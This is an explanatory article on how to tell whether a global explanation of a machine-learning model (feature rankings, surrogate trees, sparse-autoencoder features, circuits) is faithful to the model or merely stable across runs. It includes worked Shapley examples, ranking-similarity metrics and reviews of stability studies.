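# How to tell whether a global explanation of a model is faithful or only stable

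## What is a global explanation, and what would make it faithful?

Machine-learning models such as neural networks use thousands to billions of learned numbers to turn inputs into predictions, and nobody can tell how a model behaves by reading those numbers. An explanation method takes a trained model and returns something a person can read. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why a bank's model refused one applicant a loan. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a range of inputs, such as which of the applicants' details it generally relies on. People use global explanations to debug models, to check whether they rely on sex or race, and to look for scientific hypotheses about the thing the model predicts.

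*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses $f$ for the trained model, $f(x)$ for its output on an input $x$, and $E(f)$ for the explanation. Sometimes the model is its own explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) points out that a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the input, is a global explanation of its own predictions if it is small enough to understand as a whole. For most models in use, $E(f)$ is separate from $f$ and simpler, so it can be wrong about $f$.

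### Four kinds of global explanation

A feature-importance ranking orders the model's inputs by how much they matter, and "matter" has more than one definition. Permutation importance shuffles one input across the dataset, so that each patient receives some other patient's blood pressure, and records how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

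$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the feature intact}}$$

The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and 1 means that the loss doesn't change. Other authors subtract one loss from the other instead of dividing.

The other common measure comes from game theory. A feature's Shapley value for one input is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Take a model that outputs 1 when two yes/no inputs, $a$ and $b$, are both yes, and 0 otherwise, where yes and no are equally likely and the inputs are independent. Before either value is known, the expected output is 1/4. If both are yes, learning $a$ raises the expectation to 1/2 and then learning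 $b$ raises it to 1; in the other order the gains swap. Each input therefore gets the average of 1/4 and 1/2, which is 3/8. To get a global measure from these local values, analysts average the absolute Shapley values over many inputs. Over the four possible inputs here, $a$ and $b$ tie at 1/4, as they should. Without the absolute values, the positive and negative contributions would cancel to zero. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, rank features this way for a model of mortality risk over twenty years, built from 79 measurements on 14,407 participants in a US health survey.

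A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a seven-node decision tree from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree pushes the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. When used as the controller, the tree earned an estimated reward of 152.3, against 200 for the original, so it captures much of the original's behaviour but not all of it.

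Rankings and surrogates can be built from a model's inputs and outputs alone, but a dictionary of internal features requires access to the model's activations, the long list of numbers a neural network computes for each input. A single number in that list often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People then label the features by looking at the inputs that activate them. In a language model, one feature might be active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and inactive nearly everywhere else.

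A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". A circuit for that task might contain components that detect the repeated name and others that copy the remaining name to the output. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) see no difference that matters for faithfulness between circuit analysis and older explanation methods, though researchers sometimes set them apart, because a circuit account is also a description that some method recovers from the model.

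### Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. To turn that into a number one needs something to compare. The easiest case is an explanation that makes predictions itself, as a surrogate does. Write $g(x)$ for its prediction. The simplest measure of unfaithfulness is then the expected disagreement

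$$D_\mu(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\ell(f(x),\,g(x))\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs of interest and $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between the two predictions. If $\ell$ is 1 whenever model and explanation choose different classes and 0 otherwise, $1-D$ is the share of inputs on which they agree. This agreement is the usual meaning of fidelity.

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* measured fidelity as the share of test cases on which a neural network agreed with a tree built by querying it. On a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, the two agreed on 94.1% of test cases and differed on about 18 patients. The patients' true diagnoses affect only accuracy, which was 84.5% for the network and 81.8% for the tree. A tree that corrected the network's mistakes would be more accurate but less faithful, and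 therefore a worse explanation of the network.

The definition includes the distribution $\mu$, so an explanation can be faithful under one distribution and unfaithful under another. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example that also applies to global explanations, although their own measures are for local ones. An explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials if people will use the system in North America, but not if they will use it in Australia. The model and the explanation are the same in both places, but the expected disagreement between them differs, so an explanation may need a fresh check in each new setting.

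Whether a global explanation is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose a model has learned to use a column of pure noise, unrelated to the outcome and every other input. On fresh data, replacing that noise with other noise doesn't change the expected loss, so model reliance is 1 and the column is at the bottom of the permutation ranking. Its mean absolute Shapley value is still above zero, because the column affects the model's output. Both results are correct, because permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each input, while the Shapley average measures how much each input shifts the predictions. Either ranking is unfaithful only when someone uses it to answer the other question. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formalizes this by defining faithfulness only with respect to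 a specification of which inputs to compare, how to assess the model's responses and how to aggregate them. Different specifications can rank the same explanations differently.

Expected disagreement does not cover everything an explanation may imply. A feature ranking gives no prediction $g(x)$, as Subhash and colleagues note, so researchers test it by altering the highly ranked inputs and measuring how much the output changes. They can get a $g(x)$ to compare with $f(x)$ from a feature dictionary by putting the rewritten activations back into the network, and from a circuit by disabling everything outside it. But a circuit explanation is also a claim about what happens between input and output, and a different process could produce the same outputs, so fidelity is only one part of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the model's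 decision process as not directly observable, so researchers have to test the other part with proxies based on different assumptions.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than its model loses information, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a critic who looks long enough will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg thought in 2020 that the field was putting too much effort into finding such counterexamples. They wanted researchers to assess instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and in which regions of the input space.

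### Plausibility and truth about the world

An explanation can also be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, and plausibility is easy to mistake for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings of explanation quality, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They rule out human-supplied correct answers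 too, since a good explanation has to cover the model's mistakes. They worry that a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who receives the prediction alone.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being true about the world. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of published systems. Maps of the image regions that drove the predictions often highlighted the laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of the patient is which. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps were right about the networks. But laterality markers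 have nothing to do with COVID-19. Their style happened to differ between the sources of the positive and negative images, and the networks lost half their predictive performance in new hospitals.

A radiologist who dismissed those maps as medically absurd would have rejected a correct description of a bad model. The opposite error is to treat a faithful explanation as a discovery about the disease. Oh and Jin argue that better models and better explanations cannot remove this second risk. Two models might both predict a phenomenon perfectly, one through a structure like the phenomenon's own and the other through a different structure. A faithful explanation would describe either model correctly, so a scientist needs evidence about the phenomenon itself, beyond the model's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness, to tell which kind of model they have.

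### Stability compares explanations with each other

Stability is how similar explanations are when something about how they are produced changes. In general, it is $\mathbb{E}[s(E_1,E_2)]$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are explanations from two repetitions and $s$ is a similarity score. This formula does not include the model's behaviour, which is one of the two things compared in the expected disagreement. A method that always returned the same ranking, whatever the model, would therefore be perfectly stable.

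*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) measures stability and faithfulness separately, though for local explanations, in a study of language models answering clinical questions. For stability, the researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the similarity of the stated reasoning over all 45 pairs of answers. For faithfulness, they removed from the question each clinical concept the model had cited, and counted how often the answer changed.

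Subhash and colleagues found that papers use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property. These words usually refer to how much a local explanation changes when the input changes slightly. That meaning doesn't apply to a global explanation, which isn't tied to any one input. A global explanation can instead vary with the data used to explain a fixed model, the random seed of the explanation method, or the training run that produced the model.

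An analyst can first vary only the data, by keeping the mortality model fixed, drawing a new sample of patients and averaging the Shapley values again. Any change in the ranking is sampling error, and more patients will reduce it. Bastani and colleagues proved a similar result for their surrogates. With enough sampled points, the extracted tree converges to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited samples. More sampling therefore removes the variation between samples in the limit, but it doesn't close any gap between that ideal tree and the original model.

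The method's own randomness can change an explanation even when the model and data are fixed. Permutation importance depends on the particular shuffle, so *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) has analysts repeat the shuffle and report a distribution of scores. General-purpose Shapley methods sample a fraction of the possible feature combinations, so their values vary somewhat between runs. Lundberg and colleagues removed this noise for tree-based models with an algorithm that computes the values exactly. A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so its random starting point is also a source of method randomness, as long as the network under study stays the same.

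In both of these cases there is one model and one question, so if two explanations contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and instability is a sign of error. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. That is reasonable where a method's errors are random, because random errors seldom repeat. But an error built into the method recurs on every sample, so an explanation can be stable and still be wrong.

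Retraining is different because it changes the model. Suppose a dataset records height twice, in centimetres and in inches. One training run may produce a model that uses the centimetre column, and another may produce an equally accurate model that uses the inch column. The explanation "relies mainly on centimetres" is true of only one of these models, so a method that returned it for both would be stable but wrong about the other. Fisher and colleagues study this situation, known as the Rashomon effect. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. This range describes the prediction problem more than it describes any single model.

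Real models differ in this way. Bastani and colleagues trained ten neural networks on one dataset to identify the origin of wines. Five did well, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1, and five did poorly, scoring at most 0.741. A question about chlorides appeared in surrogate trees from the poor networks but in none from the good ones. That difference would have lowered a stability score over the ten trees, although it was the most useful thing they revealed.

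How much an explanation should change between models also depends on the question. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many faithfulness tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But Oh and Jin hold that quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The assumption does little harm for rankings and surrogates, because they describe how outputs depend on inputs, and two models with identical outputs on every possible input should get the same description. Circuits and feature dictionaries describe a model's internals, which may differ between two such models. Low stability scores for feature importance, like those *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) reports, can therefore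 reflect errors in the explanations or, where the models were retrained, real differences between the models.

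## How is stability measured, and what do stability studies find?

To measure the stability of a global explanation, an analyst produces it many times under slightly different conditions and checks how well the results agree. The first step is to draw resamples, for instance a hundred random selections of 70% of the data. The analyst then runs the whole procedure on each one, which usually means training a new model and explaining it. Last, the analyst scores the similarity of every pair of explanations and takes the average. With $R$ explanations this is

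$$\text{stability} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s} s(E_r,E_s).$$

Comparing 20 explanations with one another gives 190 pairs, and comparing 100 gives 4,950. Each explanation appears in many pairs, so 190 pairs provide far less information than 190 independent comparisons would. Researchers follow the same steps for circuits and sparse-autoencoder features but use different similarity scores. The scores below are for feature rankings.

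### Scoring two rankings

People who read a ranking mostly care about the top of it. Write $A_k$ and $B_k$ for the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features in two rankings. The top-$k$ Jaccard index is the number of features the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J@k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

This ignores the order within the top $k$. Average overlap takes account of order by computing the shared fraction at every depth from 1 to $k$ and averaging the results:

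$$AO@k=\frac{o_1+o_2+\dots+o_k}{k},$$

where $o_d$ is the number of features that the two top-$d$ lists share, divided by $d$.

Suppose two runs of a mortality model produce these lists:

| Rank | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | age | age |
| 2 | smoking | blood pressure |
| 3 | blood pressure | smoking |
| 4 | albumin | glucose |
| 5 | weight | albumin |

The lists share four features, and six appear in at least one of them, so $J@5 = 4/6 \approx 0.67$. The shared fractions at depths 1 to 5 are 1, 1/2, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so the average overlap is 0.81. If run B had returned its list in reverse order, with albumin first and age last, the Jaccard index would still be 0.67, but the average overlap would fall to 0.38.

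Rank correlations compare the full rankings. Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{p(p^2-1)},$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If the mortality model has only the six inputs in the table, glucose comes last in run A and weight comes last in run B. Spearman's correlation is then 0.77 and Kendall's tau is 0.60. So one pair of rankings can score anything from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the metric.

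A score also needs to be compared with a chance level. If a model has six inputs, any two top-five lists share at least four features, so their Jaccard index can't be below 0.67. The mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues has 79 inputs, so two random top-five lists would share about a third of a feature on average, and an index of 0.67 would be well above chance.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, build such chance levels from random explanations. They study local explanations by SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, but the lesson about metrics also applies to global explanations. In one test they kept a credit model fixed and changed only the background sample, the hundred rows from which SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown. When they measured the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two runs' Shapley values, almost no pair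 of runs was further apart than the random reference. When they used top-three Jaccard distance, between 10% and 65% of comparisons exceeded the reference, depending on the model and the sampling method. The two references come from different random models, so the two results are not strictly comparable. They also found, without using a reference, that a transformer model's most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. When several features have nearly equal Shapley values, a tiny change in the values can reorder them.

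### What happens on tables of data

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen) is the broadest survey so far. It compares feature rankings from linear models, tree models and neural networks, using several explanation methods, on thirteen classification and thirteen regression datasets, all tabular. For each combination, they made 100 random splits, trained on 70% of the rows, and scored the agreement between the top features. Two such training sets share about 70% of their rows, so the scores measure stability under fairly mild changes to the data.

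Most rankings were still unstable, and rankings for classification were less stable than those for regression. Stability could also differ greatly between methods. On the DNase data, a genetic dataset with more features than samples, permutation importance for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset.

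Permutation importance could have scored 0.9 without describing the forest well. If thousands of columns are redundant, shuffling any one of them may leave the loss unchanged, in which case most importances are exactly zero. Software that breaks ties by column order will then return much the same list every time. That may not have happened here, but an analyst should check for ties when one method scores so far above all the others.

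Gan and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and stability. Within a dataset, the more accurate models did not generally have more stable rankings, and no explanation method was significantly more stable on the datasets where its model predicted better. The study could have missed a moderate link, because it used thirteen datasets per task and results varied a lot between them. Still, accuracy cannot replace a stability test, because models with similar accuracy had very different stability on several datasets.

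They also report that rankings are less stable than predictions, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the two scores have different ranges. For a classifier, they score prediction stability as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the classes that the retrained models assign to a case. With two classes, this score can't fall below 1/2, even when the models split evenly, whereas the ranking score, average overlap, can fall almost to zero.

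Their clearest example of stability without truth comes from clustering, which sorts cases into groups without using labels. They applied it to the TCGA data, measurements on 445 breast cancers of five known types, after compressing the measurements into a few dimensions. They scored the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of cases that two groupings treat alike and corrects for chance, so that random groupings score about 0. Groupings from different resamples agreed moderately well with each other, but every method scored 0 against the known cancer types. The algorithms were finding something that recurs in the data but is unrelated to the types a researcher would have been looking for. Scoring 0 against the cancer types is a failure to match the world, which the previous section distinguished from unfaithfulness to a model.

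Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, show how much measured stability can depend on the choice of metric. They trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or surface transport. The data covered 5,964 shipments and 47 features, 38 of which were yes/no indicators for the destination country. They retrained each model twenty times, ranked the features by mean absolute Shapley value, and compared all 190 pairs of rankings for each model.

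| Model | Spearman, all 47 features | Jaccard, top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | not among the two highest |
| Tree ensembles (two models) | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.80 and 0.76 |

The linear model was the most stable over the full ranking, but the two tree ensembles were the most stable over the top five, where the baseline neural network had a Jaccard index of only 0.38. The results differ because the ensembles give most features an importance near zero, and noise decides the order among them. A swap between 40th and 45th place lowers Spearman's correlation as much as one between first and sixth, so this shuffling lowers the ensembles' score over the full ranking. The top-five score is the relevant one for a logistics manager who will read only the first few lines. An index of 0.80 means that two lists usually share four or five of their five features, and 0.38 means that they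 usually share two or three. Two random lists from 47 features would average about 0.06.

Agreement between different models shows the same effect. The models' average rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, mostly because the same features were useless to every model. Their top-five lists had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.44, or about three shared features. To test whether the rankings were faithful to their own models, Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's top five features with their average values. This changed the predicted probability of air freight by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. So the rankings identified features that the models use, and at least part of the disagreement reflects real differences between the models.

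In this study, unlike in the survey by Gan and colleagues, the most accurate models also had the most stable leading features, but the study covered only one dataset and six models. The stability scores also combine several sources of variation, because each repetition changed the training data, the model and the hundred shipments used for the explanation.

### MeGe, ReCo and the constant heatmap

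*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020), an older proposal, tried to score more than agreement alone. It studied image classifiers and heatmaps that mark the influential parts of an image. Each heatmap is a local explanation, but the researchers averaged over many images to get one number for each combination of network and explanation method.

They divided the images into five parts and trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they compared the heatmap from the network that had not trained on it with the heatmaps from the four that had. They measured the distance between two heatmaps as one minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation. They put the distance in a set $S^{=}$ if both networks classified the image correctly and in a set $S^{\neq}$ if exactly one did, and ignored cases where both were wrong.

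MeGe, short for mean generalizability, uses only the first set:

$$\text{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\text{mean distance in }S^{=}}$$

It is high when networks that are right about an image also have similar heatmaps for it. ReCo, short for relative consistency, compares the two sets. It looks for a threshold $\gamma$ such that the distances below it come from $S^{=}$ and those above it from $S^{\neq}$:

$$\text{ReCo}=\max_\gamma\,\big[\text{TPR}(\gamma)+\text{TNR}(\gamma)-1\big]$$

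Here TPR is the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that belong to $S^{=}$, and TNR is the share of distances above $\gamma$ that belong to $S^{\neq}$. A ReCo of 1 means the threshold separates the two sets perfectly. The idea is that one heatmap can't explain two conflicting predictions.

Fel and colleagues wanted these measures because fidelity doesn't measure how good the model is, so an explanation method can have high fidelity even for a random predictor. They tested this by adding noise to the weights in up to 30% of their networks' layers or training with up to 30% wrong labels. The fidelity scores hardly changed, while MeGe and ReCo fell. They concluded that fidelity is only a first step towards a trustworthy explanation.

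That argument is good if the aim is to find a network worth trusting together with an explanation of it, but weaker if the aim is to know whether the explanation describes the network. A correct description of a damaged network is still correct, so the damage should not lower a fidelity score. The fall in MeGe and ReCo is therefore at least partly due to the networks. Another of their experiments supports this reading. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they replaced their usual networks with ones whose output can change only slowly as the image changes. The ReCo of one heatmap method, SmoothGrad, rose from 0.15 to 0.90, although the method was the same.

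A more basic weakness of MeGe is that it gives the best possible score to a method that ignores both the network and the image and always returns the same heatmap. If that heatmap is always bright in the centre and darker towards the edges, for example, every distance is 0, so MeGe is $1/(1+0)=1$. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) had already noted, for stability between neighbouring inputs, that an explainer that gives every case the same explanation is perfectly stable, however wrong the explanation is.

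In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measured both the stability of explanations and the predictive value of their top-ranked features. Their reliability index has the same form as MeGe, 1 / (1 + average change in the explanation). In the version for time series, the change is between one time step and the next. An explainer that always gives the same explanation scored a perfect 1.0, but its top-ranked features had an $R^2$ of about 0, meaning no predictive value (an $R^2$ of 1 would mean perfect prediction). A standard method that multiplies each input by the model's sensitivity to it scored 0.21 for stability, but its top features reached an $R^2$ of 0.87. Sengupta and colleagues therefore call reliability necessary but not sufficient. They also note that MCIR, the method they favour, has zero change in their benchmark by construction, so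 its perfect scores there are not evidence that it describes the models well.

ReCo does not reward the constant heatmap in this way. All the distances in both sets are 0, so no threshold can separate the sets. Strictly, the score is undefined, because no distance lies above the threshold and TNR becomes 0/0. With the usual definition of balanced accuracy, the score would be 0.

But ReCo only requires explanations to differ when predictions conflict. A method could easily meet this requirement by storing one fixed heatmap for each class and returning the map for whichever class the network predicts. If two networks both classify a photograph of a cat correctly, they get the same cat map, so the distance between their explanations is 0. If one predicts "cat" and the other "dog", the maps differ. The method therefore scores 1 on both MeGe and ReCo, even though its maps contain no information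 about the network except its prediction, which the user already had.

Milder versions of the problem occur with real methods. On CIFAR-10, the heatmap method integrated gradients had a slightly higher MeGe than RISE, another heatmap method (0.58 against 0.56), but much lower fidelity (0.11 against 0.84). Fidelity here is the correlation between the importance a heatmap gives to a group of pixels and the drop in the network's score when those pixels are blanked out. Fel and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients gains its stability from a step that multiplies the result by the image. All five networks receive the same image, so that step makes their heatmaps alike whatever the networks have learned. The ReCo scores did differ clearly, at 0.11 for integrated gradients and 0.52 for RISE.

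### What a high or low score is evidence for

The usual argument for stability is that it is a prerequisite for accepting a finding. Gan and colleagues argue that researchers rarely have a true interpretation to compare with, but can always check whether a finding survives a small change to the data, and that nobody should accept it as a discovery if it doesn't. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, add the practical concern that unstable explanations undermine clinicians' trust even when the predictions stay correct.

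The argument is convincing for claims about the data or about a class of models. If blood pressure is among the top five predictors of mortality in only half of the resamples, a researcher shouldn't publish it as a top-five predictor. But a claim about one particular model, such as the one a bank uses to decide on loans, doesn't require stability under retraining, because retraining produces a different model.

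Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that faithfulness and stability can conflict. Equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair of features, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. A faithful ranking must then put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking must use the same order for both. No ranking can meet both conditions and also be complete, which means always putting one of the two features ahead. When the features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

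Their remedy is to average the importance scores over at least 25 trained models and report a tie where the order is unstable. This makes the ranking more stable but less complete. The average is a sensible summary of what such models tend to use, but it can mislead a customer of the bank, because the bank's one model may depend heavily on income while the report shows a tie.

*Agree to Disagree*, by Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, provides evidence that low scores often come from the models. They retrained classifiers on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only details such as the random seed or the order of the training examples. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models an explanation came from. Explanations are 100% consistent if this classifier can only guess, and 0% consistent if it is always right. Deep networks averaged about 33%, while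 support vector machines, an older kind of model, reached 94%. Training a support vector machine is a problem with a single best solution, so a new seed leads to practically the same model, whereas retraining a deep network produces a different model each time. The explanation methods alone therefore don't account for the low figure for deep networks. Because a classifier can exploit a slight but systematic difference, the figure also doesn't mean that two thirds of each explanation changed.

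Stability scores also depend on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting compared heatmaps from an early and a late stage of training for three chest X-ray networks, using 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages. They measured stability as the Jaccard index of the highlighted pixels. InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 with the heatmap method LayerCAM (0.777 to 0.699) but lower with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 to 0.690). A claim that one network has more stable explanations than another is therefore incomplete without the method. Because the networks kept learning between the two stages, some of the change in the heatmaps may have accurately reflected changes in the networks.

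An analyst can look for the cause of a low stability score by varying one thing at a time. Hwang and colleagues first changed the training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then changed the explainer's background sample while keeping the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their two smaller datasets, while changing the background sample caused more on the two larger ones. Only disagreement from the explainer is plainly an error, because the model being explained has not changed.

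Removing the disagreement between repeated explanations doesn't necessarily remove the error. One popular fix replaces the random background sample with a few typical rows produced by the K-means algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated explanations much more alike. They also compared each explanation with a reference computed from the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from the reference by more than the chance level in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but in only 6% with random samples. Shapley values depend on the background data, so using the K-means summary slightly changes the quantity being computed, and the repeated explanations agree on that changed quantity. An analyst who wanted Shapley values for the full data would have done better with random samples, even though they were less stable.

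## How can a stable explanation be wrong about the model?

The K-means shortcut made repeated explanations agree with each other but not with the reference, and a little algebra shows why this can happen with any method. Suppose an analyst estimates one feature's importance several times. Write $\theta$ for the correct value and $\hat\theta_r$ for the estimate from repetition $r$:

$$\hat\theta_r=\theta+b+\varepsilon_r$$

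Here $b$ is an error that recurs in every repetition, and $\varepsilon_r$ is a random error that averages zero. The difference between two repetitions is

$$\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2=\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2,$$

because $\theta$ and $b$ cancel. In statistics $b$ is the bias, and the spread of the random errors is the variance. The average squared error of an estimate is $b^2+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$, and comparing repetitions reveals only the second term. The correct value cancels too, so close agreement doesn't show that the estimates are anywhere near it.

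More data reduces an explanation's variance but usually not its bias. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several good models on growing subsets of five public datasets and compared their Shapley values. The explanations varied a lot with fewer than 128 samples, but those from different models converged with more data. They treat this as guidance on how much data an explanation needs to be trustworthy. Convergence is good evidence that sampling noise is no longer the main problem. But they explained every model with the same method, so the explanations would still share any error built into that method.

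### An unused feature that gets credit every time

For example, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ outputs its first input. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model never uses $x_2$, so an explanation of what it uses should give $x_2$ an importance of zero.

Shapley values depend on $v(S)$, the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. There are two common ways to fill in the unknown features. The observational version, also called conditional, averages over the values that tend to occur together with the known ones. The interventional version, also called marginal, draws the unknown features from the whole population, whatever the known values are:

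$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two agree only when the features are independent. The two yes/no inputs in the earlier Shapley example were independent, so the choice made no difference there.

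It matters here. Before either input is known, the expected output is 0. In the observational version, learning $x_2$ first raises the expectation to $0.9x_2$, because a high $x_2$ usually comes with a high $x_1$. Learning $x_2$ second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9x_2+0)=0.45x_2,\qquad \phi_1=\tfrac12\big(x_1+(x_1-0.9x_2)\big)=x_1-0.45x_2.$$

The mean absolute values are about 0.50 for $x_1$ and 0.36 for $x_2$. If an analyst estimates them from 1,000 inputs, the standard errors are about 0.01, so different samples will give nearly the same values. With 100,000 inputs, the standard errors fall to about 0.001, and the estimate for $x_2$ is still about 0.36.

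In the interventional version, fixing $x_2$ alone leaves the expected output at 0, so $\phi_2=0$ and $\phi_1=x_1$. The mean absolute values of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are about 0.80 and 0.

Both versions put $x_1$ first, but the order of the other features can still be wrong. Suppose the model also makes slight use of a third, independent input, so that $f=x_1+0.3x_3$. The observational importance of $x_3$ is 0.24, which is below the 0.36 for $x_2$, a feature the model ignores. With 1,000 inputs the gap is more than ten standard errors, so practically every resample will rank $x_2$ above $x_3$.

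The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients with ten features each. The model used only three of the features, but the observational Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well.

They also describe a more extreme case, in which the analyst computes the observational averages directly from the dataset and no value in a patient's record occurs in any other record. Fixing any one feature then leaves only that patient's own record to average over, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and the later ones get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share. This is true of any model, so adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would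 make age, sex and body mass index tie on every resample, however differently the model used them. Averaging over patients with similar values, instead of identical ones, breaks the tie, but the results then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

### True to the model or true to the data

The 0.36 for $x_2$ correctly measures how much an observer can learn about the model's output from $x_2$, which is a lot given the correlation of 0.9. The mistake is to read it as a measure of what the model uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither interventional nor observational values are right in general. The analyst should choose between them according to whether the purpose calls for an explanation that is true to the model, which interventional values give, or one that is true to the data, which observational values give.

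Their example of the first purpose is a bank that refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know what drove this particular model's decision, so a feature that the model doesn't use should get no credit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal argument for the interventional version in such cases. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real-world quantities they represent affect each other. To find the effect of one input, we set the value passed to the model and let the other inputs vary as they normally do. This gives the interventional formula without requiring us to know how income affects debt or the reverse. The argument is convincing whenever we want to know what a given model uses, including when we are debugging it or checking whether it uses a forbidden column.

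Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on loan data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked the features for each applicant, replaced them one by one with their average values, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced much larger falls. But this result was close to guaranteed. Their model was linear in the log odds, and for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional value is

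$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the log odds change when the mean replaces the feature. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it isn't independent evidence for them. Nor do the values tell applicants what would happen if they earned more, because a higher income might change several other inputs too.

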